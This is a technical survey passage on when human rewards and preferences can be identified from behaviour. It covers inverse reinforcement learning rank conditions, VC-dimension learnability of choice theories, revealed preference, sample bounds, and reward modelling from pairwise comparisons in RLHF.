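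Amin and Singh consider that much control unrealistic, so they also tested a learner that could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best estimate was still off by more than 5 for some square. A learner that chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible reduced the largest error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly drawn mazes, the largest error was 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the selective learner reached after 16. These figures are averages over 20 simulations with a perfectly optimising agent.

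In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner can instead keep the environment fixed and vary a known reward that it adds to the person's own. If it offers added reward for going to a reference state and finds the amount at which the person switches, it has measured the state in units of that reward. This fixes the scale and leaves only the additive constant undetermined. The number of demonstrations does not grow with the number of states.

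The guarantee is weaker when the learner cannot choose the tasks. The learner then proposes a plan for each task, and the person corrects it only when the plan is clearly worse than their own. The number of corrections is at most of order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, and no method can reduce it below order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case. This limits the number of mistakes, but the learner may never identify the reward. For example, if the same task keeps recurring, the learner can copy the first correction and learn nothing more.

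The same limit applies when the reward is taught deliberately. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than the other. A reward taught in the less ambiguous grid works in both, but one taught only in the more ambiguous grid can fail elsewhere.

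### A rank condition that a computer can check

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair covers all possible functions $w$ and $\tilde w$, which makes it awkward to verify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a rank condition. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Two softmax agents with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if

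$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The matrix has a row for each equation and a column for each unknown. The required rank is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal the constant. For the student and the closed road, the matrix has four rows and a rank of three, so the pair meets this requirement. Additional environments add more blocks of rows and columns.

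The condition often holds without a large difference between the environments. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance of a random slip from 20% to 40% was enough to meet the condition, and so was changing only the discount factor.

Some features of the world prevent full identification of rewards, however many people the observer watches. One is an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, which no one's actions affect. If the student's reward rises by 5 in every sunny hour, all her plans gain equally and her behaviour stays the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that an environment with such a variable never allows full identification. This does no harm while she cannot change the weather she gets, but it matters if an assistant has to advise her on moving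 to a sunnier city.

They also give a condition for acting well without fully identifying the reward. Suppose a learner has behaviour from two environments and has to plan in a third. Adding the third to the matrix brings in $n$ new unknowns. If the rank rises by exactly $n$, behaviour in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward, so every reward function that fits the first two gives an optimal policy there. If the rank rises by more, some reward function that fits the first two will give a suboptimal policy in the third.

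Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid in which wind from one of four directions pushes the agent an extra step, giving 400 states. The reward was not identifiable, as the theorem implies. However, after observations under four different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a pattern the learner had not seen. The researchers conjecture that four patterns were enough because there are four wind directions.

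### Restrictions on the reward function

If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the observer has to find $d$ weights instead of $nk$ separate rewards. The matrix in the rank condition gains columns for the features, and the required rank becomes $2n+d-1$. If no combination of the features produces a constant reward, the required rank is $2n+d$, and meeting it also determines the reward's additive constant.

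Rolland and colleagues applied this to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. The model has 400 states. With two environments and no restriction on the reward, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. They then assumed that the reward depends only on sales, remaining capital and investment. The rank reached the required 803, and the method exactly recovered the weights 1, 1 and −1 of the simulated firm's reward, which did have this form. The rank does not depend on the firm's behaviour, so it would still be 803 for a real firm that violated the assumption by also caring about its reputation.

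Restricting the reward to the *state* can make a single environment sufficient. Suppose the student cares where she is but not whether she stays or moves, so both actions have the same reward in each place. In the "before" column of the table, the library rows require $v(1)-v(2)=1.54$, but the home rows require $v(1)-v(2)=0$, so no reward of this kind explains her behaviour. Such a reward would have explained it if she had left home 80% of the time, and the library would then have been worth 1.54 more per hour than home. This restriction is an assumption about the person that her behaviour can refute, whereas the economists' anchor action can accommodate any policy.

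Even when some state-only reward fits, it may not be the only one. Cao and colleagues show that, if each action has exactly one possible result, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of direct alternatives connects all the states. Two states are direct alternatives if the person can choose between them from some state, possibly one of the two. The result also covers uncertain outcomes if the available actions are varied enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that a shaping term can be the same for every action in a state only if the potential is constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the environments meeting this condition are the same ones in which two discount factors identify an unrestricted reward.

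A deadline can substitute for a second environment. Suppose the student has the rewards recovered above, and the library and her home both close for good at midnight. In the last hour she has no future to consider, so she stays in the library 62% of the time. In the hour before, she stays 75% of the time, because being in the library for the last hour is worth something to her. Well before midnight, she stays close to 80% of the time. Her choices in the last hour show how staying compares with moving in each place, and her choices in the hour before show how the two places compare. Together they determine all four rewards up to a constant.

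In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when the reward of each step can be recovered from the behaviour of softmax agents whose actions have deterministic results. This behaviour reveals the total reward of every route from the starting point, up to a constant. If the agent can get from any state to any other and the deadline is far enough away, these totals determine the reward of each step if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all round trips.

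If every move on a chessboard changes the colour of the square, every round trip has an even number of moves. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward on every black square and subtracting 1 on every white square changes the total reward of all routes of a given length from the same start by the same amount, so the observer cannot detect the change. Letting the piece stay still on one square removes the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze use a design in which the mouse can stay where it is.

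The argument assumes that the reward does not change as the deadline approaches. If the reward can change, the shaping ambiguity returns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in problems with a deadline, behaviour determines a time-varying reward only up to shaping and changes to events that never occur. The proof covers very general states and actions, including continuous ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same ambiguity and considers two other restrictions, sparsity (the reward changes only occasionally) and low rank (a few underlying patterns generate the whole table of rewards).

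### Equations that magnify errors

All these conditions concern exact policies, but an observer has only estimates. Suppose that in the second environment the road is not closed but blocked on a fraction $q$ of the student's attempts to leave the library. For each environment, add the logarithm of her odds of staying in the library to the logarithm of her odds of staying at home, and call the sums $L$ and $\tilde L$. The equations then give

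$$\tilde v(1)-\tilde v(2)=\frac{L-\tilde L}{0.9\,q}.$$

Any error in the odds carries through this division into $v(1)-v(2)$. Suppose the observer records that she originally stayed in the library 81% of the time when the true figure is 80%. The estimate of $v(1)-v(2)$ is then wrong by 0.07 if the road is fully closed, but by 7 if it is blocked once in a hundred attempts. An observer who used the second estimate to forecast what she does under a full closure would predict that she stays 0.3% of the time instead of 62%. If the observer had recorded 79%, the forecast would be 99.9%.

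About 1,600 hours of observation in the library give a standard error of one percentage point. The observer would need 10,000 times as many hours, or more than 1,800 years, to get the same accuracy from the rarely blocked road as from the closed one. The rank is three in both cases, so the observer could not predict this difference from the rank condition.

A system of equations that magnifies errors in this way is *ill-conditioned*. Cao and colleagues propose measuring how ill-conditioned a system is by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and the smallest is always zero here because of the free constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar quantity for a learner that can vary only the added payments, not the environment. The learner's error bound is inversely proportional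 to a score for how differently the available plans distribute the person's time among the states.

Small random errors in estimated transition probabilities can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition table is within $\delta$ of the true one, the rank condition holds for the true matrix whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\delta\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor, where $k$ is the number of actions. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it must exceed $2.85\,\delta$. Halving $\delta$ takes about four times as many observations.

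### What the theorems require of a person

The person must have the same reward function in every environment, and the theorems for two or more "experts" require different people to share one. Even someone whose wants never change can violate this requirement if they care about the results of their actions. In the motorway example, the new lane could raise the average reward for taking the motorway from 2 to 3.6 without changing the driver's tastes, so $r(s,a)$ would change. Comparing discount factors within one environment avoids this problem, but comparing environments with different transition probabilities does not. Whether people's tastes stay constant across settings is a question for experiments.

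The observer must also know the choice rule, including the noise level in each environment. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the idealised model. Their results extend to a wider family of rules, in which another strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus for keeping choices random. Rolland and colleagues leave open whether any of these rules describes people better. The results of Amin and Singh assume a person who never errs.

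A wrong discount factor distorts the inferred preferences, though the observer may be able to detect the error using the leftover equations. If the observer assumed that $\gamma=0.5$ for the student, the inferred advantage of an hour spent staying in the library over one spent staying at home would be 1.37 instead of 0.57. The model would also predict that she stays at home 46% of the time after the closure. With enough observations, the observer would find that the true figure is 40%, but couldn't tell from the mismatch which assumption was wrong.

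Both the person and the observer have to know the transition probabilities. Suppose nobody has told the student that the road is closed, and she still stays 80% of the time in the library and 50% at home. The equations then have a solution, unique up to a constant, and every check succeeds. The solution is reward A, the logarithm of her old choice frequencies. The same thing happens with any softmax model when behaviour does not respond to a change. The observer would mistake the student's ignorance of the closure for indifference to her destination.

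## Mathematical results: what statistical learning theory adds

Most of the theorems so far describe an observer who knows the person's policy exactly. Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to a finite sample will perform on new cases. It gives bounds on how many observations are enough for accurate prediction, and that number can be small even when the preference behind the choices stays unknown.

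### Learning to predict choices

Suppose a person has an ideal room temperature and always prefers the setting closer to it. An observer asks questions such as "18 or 20 degrees?". If the person picks 20, the ideal is above the midpoint, 19, and if the person picks 18, it is below. After many questions, the possible ideals lie between the nearest midpoint below the true ideal and the nearest one above it.

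The observer draws questions independently from a fixed source and wants to predict the answers to further questions from that source with an error of at most 5%. A prediction is wrong only when the new question's midpoint falls between the true ideal and the estimated one. On each side of the true ideal is a stretch, starting at the ideal, that contains 5% of the midpoints. Once the observer has asked a question with a midpoint in each stretch, every ideal that fits the answers also predicts at least 95% of new answers. The chance that $n$ questions miss at least one of the stretches is at most $2\times 0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=72$. Learning theorists call a guarantee that the error is small with high probability *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. This guarantee holds for every ideal temperature and every source of questions, provided the new questions come from the same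 source as the old ones.

This works because the observer considers only a limited class of preferences. A class *shatters* a set of questions if every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of questions it shatters. The class of ideal temperatures has VC dimension 1. A single question can get either answer, but two questions can't get every combination of answers. If their midpoints are 19 and 22, for example, nobody would choose the cooler setting in the first and the warmer one in the second, because their ideal would have to be both below 19 and above 22.

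A small relaxation changes this completely. Let the person still have an ideal of 21 degrees, but dislike cold and heat at different and varying rates. Then the questions "18 or 24?", "19 or 23?" and "20 or 22?" can get any pattern of answers, and so can any number of questions nested in this way. The VC dimension is now infinite. (Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, offer this wider class as an example of a finite dimension, but their argument overlooks nested questions.)

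A class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, apart from a technical condition. If $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure, the number of questions needed is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute, since some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

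### Which theories of choice are learnable

Basu and Echenique calculated the VC dimension of three theories of how people choose between bets whose payoffs depend on an uncertain event, such as tomorrow's weather. In expected utility theory, the person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and picks the bet with the higher average payoff. This theory's VC dimension equals the number of states, so with ten states it needs only a modest amount of data.

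People often violate expected utility theory, for example by preferring bets with known odds in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. Economists developed more flexible theories to accommodate this. In Choquet expected utility, the person attaches a weight to every set of states, and the weights need not add up as probabilities do. This model's VC dimension is at least 252 for ten states and 184,756 for twenty. In max–min expected utility, the person considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them. With three or more states, this model's VC dimension is infinite, so no amount of data gives a PAC guarantee. These results assume that the person cares only about average payoffs and that the analyst places no further restrictions on beliefs. Limiting the max–min model to a fixed number of extreme distributions makes its dimension finite.

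A realistic model of human choice therefore requires more data. Flexibility also makes a good fit weaker evidence. If a theory shatters a questionnaire, it can fit any set of answers, so we learn nothing about the person from the fit. The softmax model with an unrestricted reward function has the same problem in a single environment, where it can fit every policy that gives each action some probability.

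The structure of the model can matter more than the number of attributes it covers. A *conditional preference network* records dependencies between preferences, such as when a diner's choice between red and white wine depends on the main course. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) reports that with $n$ yes-or-no attributes, the VC dimension grows as $2^n$ if any attribute may depend on any others, but roughly as $n2^k$ if each depends on at most $k$. For 20 attributes, $2^n$ is about a million, while $n2^k$ is 80 when $k=2$. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) reports a similar effect for preferences over time. A model that gives each of $T$ periods its own weight has a VC dimension between $T-1$ and $T+1$. If polynomials of degree at most $d$ generate the weights, as they do under ordinary discounting, the dimension grows only as the logarithm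 of $d$.

### Purchases of many goods

Economists have traditionally inferred preferences from shopping records. *Learning from revealed preference* (Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra, 2006) began a line of work that uses past purchases to forecast future ones, and *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) continued it. Beigman and Vohra showed that the class of all demand functions is too rich to be learnable, although some useful narrower classes are learnable. Assuming only that a shopper maximises some sensible utility function therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

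The assumption does restrict behaviour. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. A consistent shopper will not buy B in another week when A would have cost less, and her purchases will not form longer cycles of this kind either. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases with no such cycle always fit some well-behaved utility function.

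*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) measures how much this requirement excludes. It calculates what share of all the ways a shopper could spend her budgets passes the test. In an example with two weeks and two goods, the share is 82%, and adding a third good raises it to about 95%. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof requires price ratios to stay within fixed limits and prices to keep varying across goods.

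This is because at each step of a cycle, the shopper could have afforded the basket from one week, say week 2, at the prices of another, say week 1. In at least one step of every cycle, goods are on average more expensive, relative to the budget, in week 1 than in week 2. Week 2's basket is then affordable in week 1 only if it is weighted heavily towards the few goods that are cheaper in week 1. This happens easily with two goods. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money widely, so a basket weighted that heavily becomes as rare as a long series of coin tosses with far too few heads.

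The effect is already large with few goods. In simulations with prices modelled on the grocery purchases of 2,100 households in Denver, over 90% of possible behaviour passed the test with ten observations and nine goods. With 20 observations, it took only 13 goods to reach that level. Even with 50 observations, 95% passed when there were 20 goods.

These are shares of possible behaviour, not of actual shoppers, who do not divide their money at random. A real shopper with inconsistent tastes might therefore fail more or less often than these shares suggest. Under the benchmark price distribution, a randomly chosen basket from one week would on average cost about 2.7 times another week's budget. With many goods, then, the shopper usually cannot afford either of two baskets when she buys the other, so her purchases do not reveal which one she prefers.

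Additional assumptions can restore some of the lost information. If the shopper's taste for one group of goods does not depend on what she buys from other groups, the analyst can treat each group as a smaller problem. With 24 goods and ten observations, 99.96% of behaviour passed the unrestricted test. Requiring utility to be a sum over six groups of four goods reduced this to 0.5%, while using three groups of eight reduced it only to 66%. The restricted test rejects more behaviour, but partly because it also tests whether the analyst chose the right groups.

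### Accurate predictions, unknown weights

A learner may not find the right preference even when the class is learnable. The possible pairs of weights the commuter gives to flat ground and a river view form a class with a very small VC dimension, but her choices in her own town depend only on the sum of the two weights. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore both predict her choices correctly on every new trip there.

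A little variation in the features may not help either. Suppose one trip in a hundred gives her a choice between a flat inland road and a hilly river road. A learner with an error rate of 1% could be wrong about all of these trips and still meet its guarantee. If she then moves to a town where all her choices are of this kind, that learner's error rate will be 100%. In general, if no kind of question becomes more than $R$ times as common in the new setting, the error rate rises at most $R$-fold, and here $R$ is 100. There is no bound for questions that never occurred in the old setting.

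Accurate prediction identifies a person's preferences when the data vary in every direction. Suppose the person always takes the option with the higher weighted sum of features, and the differences between the two options are equally likely to point in any direction. Two sets of weights at an angle $\theta$ to each other then disagree on a fraction $\theta/180°$ of the questions. A learner that mispredicts 1% of the answers therefore has weights 1.8° from the true ones, so their relative sizes are nearly correct. The same guarantee about prediction can hold when the questions vary in fewer directions, but it may not then determine the weights.

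### When fitted preferences converge to the true one

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) turned this idea into a general theorem. An experimenter offers a person a growing list of choices between two alternatives. After each answer, she picks any preference from a given class that agrees with all the answers so far. Under certain conditions, her estimates converge to the person's true preference, whichever fitting preferences she picks.

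One condition is that the listed alternatives come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and that the person eventually compares every pair on the list. Preferences must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in an alternative cannot reverse a strict preference. These requirements rule out large gaps like the one in the commuter's data.

The preferences in the class must also be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever a person likes one option at least as much as another, they strictly prefer some option very close to the first over some option very close to the second. This excludes people who are indifferent over a whole region. Without some such condition, the experimenter could never rule out that the person is indifferent to everything, just as the zero reward function fits every policy of a perfect optimiser.

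The last main condition is that the class be *closed*, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class converges, its limit is also in the class. Suppose a person prefers more money to less, and an experimenter offers them amounts up to £1 but never £0. The experimenter could fit a utility function that is high at £0, drops steeply until some tiny amount, and then rises. If that amount is smaller than anything she has offered so far, the function agrees with every answer. She can repeat this after each new question with an even smaller amount. Her estimates then converge to a preference that treats £0 as just as good as any other sum, which is not locally strict even though every estimate was.

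Assuming that people prefer more money to less removes this problem. Chambers and colleagues show that, in many economic settings, a class of preferences meets the conditions if all its preferences agree on a direction of improvement, such as more money, and satisfy a weak form of transitivity. The class of expected-utility preferences over a finite set of prizes also meets them if it excludes total indifference.

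The second theorem allows for mistakes. The experimenter now draws the questions at random from the whole range of alternatives, with zero probability of a tie, and chooses the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. Her estimates converge in probability to the true preference as long as the person picks the preferred option more than half the time on every question. She does not have to know how often the person errs, or whether errors are more common when the options are close. The theorems about softmax agents, by contrast, require her to know the exact choice rule.

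Because the experimenter does not use error rates, she cannot infer the strength of a preference from them. The theorem also fails if someone chooses the worse option more often than the better one. For example, if someone chooses the worse option 60% of the time in one kind of question, the experimenter will infer the reverse ranking for those questions.

Neither convergence nor PAC-learnability implies the other. The commuter's weights are PAC-learnable but will never be recovered from her own town. The preferences of shoppers who like more of both of two goods are not PAC-learnable. When no basket in a set has more of both goods than another, these shoppers can rank the set in any order, so the VC dimension is infinite. The theorem still guarantees that the experimenter's estimates converge to a shopper's true ranking, but no single number of questions would be enough for every such shopper.

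When the VC dimension is finite, Chambers and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of questions needed. For expected utility over $d$ prizes, if mistaken choices become rarer in proportion to the difference in utility, the bound grows as $1/\eta^{8d-4}$, where $\eta$ is the permitted error in the estimated utilities. With three prizes, halving $\eta$ multiplies the bound by about a million. Far fewer questions may be needed, since the proof shows only that this many are enough.

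### From a ranking to a utility function

An analyst can recover how a person ranks the alternatives without recovering the person's utilities for them. Suppose someone prefers walking to taking the bus, and an analyst estimates the utilities of the two options as 6 and 5, then 5.5 and 5, then 5.25 and 5, and so on. Every estimate ranks the options correctly, but the utilities approach a tie. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) prove that the same can happen in expected utility theory, where the utility function is unique up to its zero point and scale. Even if the analyst keeps the overall size of the utilities constant, the estimates can still end up at total indifference.

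Their remedy is to fix the utility scale at both ends. For gambles over sums of money between a lowest and a highest amount, they set the utility of the lowest to 0 and that of the highest to 1. If utility never falls as the amount rises, estimates of the utility function converge whenever the estimated preferences do. The magnitudes come from the gambles, as they did when Amin and Singh's learner placed each state's reward between the worst and the best. The result covers expected utility and several more flexible theories, and the person's beliefs about uncertain events can be recovered along with the utilities.

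This approach relies on the assumption that everyone prefers more money. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of their work on rankings, points out that no such assumption is reasonable for objects such as places at different schools, because people need not agree on which is better. The same is true of the commuter's river view. For an expected-utility maximiser with finitely many options, a different normalisation is enough. The utilities must add up to zero and have a fixed overall size, which prevents them from shrinking towards a tie.

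*Recovering utility* also bounds the error when choices between bundles of $d$ goods are noisy. The utility of a bundle is the amount $u$ such that the person would be equally happy with $u$ units of every good. If this utility function cannot change too abruptly, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(2d)}$ with $n$ choices. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many choices with three goods and about a million times as many with ten. The theorem requires the chance of a correct choice to stay above a fixed level that is greater than one half. Softmax choices don't meet this condition, because the chance approaches one half as the options become equally good.

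### Many features, few of which matter

With 1,000 unknown weights, a learner would normally need 1,000 independent equations. But if only a few weights differ from zero, far fewer can be enough, even when nobody knows in advance which ones they are. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed the theory of this *sparse recovery* in the mid-2000s. If $s$ of $k$ weights are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows as

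$$s\log(k/s).$$

Each measurement is a weighted sum of all the unknowns with random coefficients, and the learner picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For $k=1000$ and $s=10$, $s\ln(k/s)$ is about 46. The constant multiplying this term depends on the method. A standard bound for this case, $2s\ln(k/s)+5s/4$, gives about 105 exact measurements.

A choice between two options usually supplies only a yes or no, a case covered by *one-bit* versions of the theory. For a fixed accuracy, the number of answers needed again grows as $s\log(k/s)$, and higher accuracy takes more. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000, so just determining which ten matter takes at least 78 yes-or-no answers. If the answers contain no random errors, they determine only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling every weight changes no answer.

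These results require questions that mix the features thoroughly. An experimenter can construct pairs of options that differ in many features at random, but in everyday choices features often vary together. In the commuter's town, the equation $w_f+w_v=2$ has two solutions with a single non-zero weight, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and they are equally sparse, so favouring sparse answers does not help to choose between them. Her true weights, 1.5 and 0.5, are not sparse, so a learner restricted to sparse answers would miss them.

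The student's rewards for staying and moving raise the same difficulty. The sparsest reward functions that fit her behaviour before the road closed have two non-zero entries, and there are six of them. Their predictions of how often she will stay in the library after the closure range from 50% to 99.6%. Sparsity helps only if it holds for the particular features in the model, and whether human values have few dimensions at all is an empirical question.

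### How many demonstrations are enough to match an expert

A learner doesn't need to recover the weights to perform nearly as well as the person. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. It also assumes that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights total at most 1. The learner computes the discounted total of each feature in every demonstration, averages these totals across demonstrations, and looks for a policy with nearly the same averages. Such a policy earns nearly the same reward as the person does, whichever permitted weights are correct.

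To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's performance with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following number of demonstrations is sufficient:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. A feature's discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its average over $m$ demonstrations misses the true value by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2m\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2)$. If all $k$ averages are within $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ of their true values, the vector of averages is within $\epsilon/2$ of the true vector, which leaves $\epsilon/2$ for the learner's own mismatch. Setting $\tau = \epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ and limiting the total probability of failure to $\delta$ gives the formula.

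For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sufficient numbers of demonstrations are:

| Number of features | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 21 billion |

These figures are upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer demonstrations, and a different argument lowers the bounds. Because the weights total at most 1, an error of $\epsilon/2$ in every feature changes the reward by at most $\epsilon/2$. A learner that controls the largest error instead of the length of the whole error vector therefore needs $k$ times fewer demonstrations. For 1,000 features and $\gamma=0.9$, this reduces 212 million to about 212,000. The figures are higher at $\gamma=0.99$ because the largest possible total reward is 100, compared with 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, so the same $\epsilon$ requires ten times the relative precision. If $\epsilon$ were 1% of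 the maximum in both cases, the two columns would be identical.

The bound also does not guarantee that the learner will recover the reward. In the commuter's town, a policy that matches her use of flat roads and river roads does equally well whether she cares about the ground, the view or both. The guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place. In the other town, no one has measured the averages the learner would have to match.

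More recent work on IRL tries to estimate all the reward functions compatible with the expert's behaviour, instead of choosing one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a lower limit for this task, which no algorithm can beat. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and a deadline after $H$ steps, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\big(S+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

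even if the learner can sample any action in any state. With many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the requirement. Unlike the bound of Abbeel and Ng, this result does prove that a certain amount of data is necessary. But the samples only locate the boundaries of the set of compatible rewards more precisely. They do not make the true set any smaller.

### Applying these results to reward learning

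The theorems about choices between two alternatives assume that the person compares the alternatives themselves. In a sequence of decisions, a person compares actions by their long-run worth $Q$, which includes everything that may follow. Fitting a model to the student's choices therefore recovers the difference in $Q$ between staying and moving, but it still doesn't determine how much of that difference is immediate reward and how much is future value. To use the theorems for rewards, an observer has to offer direct comparisons of outcomes or obtain the missing equations from other environments.

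PAC bounds usually assume independent observations, but each state in a demonstration depends on the one before it. A thousand decisions from one long demonstration can therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by treating each whole demonstration as one observation, which is partly why their bound requires so many demonstrations when applied to a real person.

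The true preference must lie in the class that the learner considers, and the assumptions about how people choose must hold. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which infers how bad a decision-maker considers different mistakes to be, assumes that the learner knows the distribution of cases and that the person maximises expected utility. It acknowledges that the distribution is rarely known in practice and that people may not maximise expected utility. If the class does not contain the true preference, a learner with enough data will still find the best predictor in the class for the setting the data came from, but that predictor's weights may not describe anything the person wants.

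Finally, preferences learned in one setting transfer to another only if the observed choices vary in every direction that matters in the new setting, and vary enough to outweigh the noise. A learner can check this for the features in its model by comparing how they vary in the two settings. It cannot check this for a feature that the model leaves out, such as the sound of traffic on the commuter's river road.

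## Mathematical results: comparisons, mixed populations and partial views

In most of the results so far, one person supplies all the data and knows what the options are. Both conditions often fail in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses from a language model. Engineers fit a reward function to these comparisons and train the model to score well on it. The comparisons come from many people, who may disagree, and an evaluator often cannot check everything the model did.

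### What pairs of options determine

Under the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta=1$, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the difference in their total rewards. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each option's reward is 1 higher than the next, and the person should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they picked A over C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards would fit all three percentages. With ten options, nine comparisons that link them all determine every difference in reward, and the other 36 pairs can be used to test the formula.

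Comparisons never reveal the absolute level of reward. This makes no difference if the assistant has to pick one of the ten options, but it matters if the assistant could also do nothing, unless doing nothing was one of the options compared.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025) that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, one person's comparisons have to meet the same rank condition as the commuter's trips. Recovering 1,000 weights therefore takes at least 1,000 different comparisons from the same person, each repeated often enough to measure its odds. Few people will answer that many questions, so engineers usually pool the answers of many people.

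### Average reward and spread

Bradley-Terry fixes the amount of noise in advance, so it can represent an even vote only as equal rewards. Yet two bland answers and two divisive jokes might both split the vote evenly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that tries to tell these cases apart by giving each response an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$. The response's value varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution, and

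$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Fang and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all the averages does not change any comparison, and neither does multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number. If 84% of people prefer one response to another, its average advantage could be 1 with a combined spread of 1, or 10 with a combined spread of 10.

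The proof does not show that these are the only undetectable changes, and in small problems there are more. Three responses have three averages and three spreads. Fixing the level and the scale leaves four unknowns, but three responses form only three pairs. Five responses leave eight unknowns and form ten pairs, so there are enough comparisons that they could reveal the relative spreads. Even then, if all the averages are equal, every vote splits evenly and the spreads could be anything.

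Two extra questions about each response remove the ambiguity. Evaluators might say whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let these *anchor* questions correspond to thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$ on the reward scale, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the shares of people who say yes. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

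Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 1. If 84% of evaluators call response X acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If 69% call response Y acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its average is also 1, but its spread is 2. A direct comparison of X and Y would split evenly and would not reveal the difference in spread.

The method requires everyone to put the thresholds in the same place. If people disagree about what counts as acceptable, the formulas treat that disagreement as variation in how much people value the response. Fang and colleagues recovered both quantities in a simulation and report better predictions on four preference datasets. But the anchor labels in those datasets came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so they cannot establish how widely people's own valuations vary.

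### Several objectives

People may also hesitate because an option is better in one respect and worse in another. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each option has a value for each of $d$ objectives, such as speed and safety, and the learner is given $d$ but not the values.

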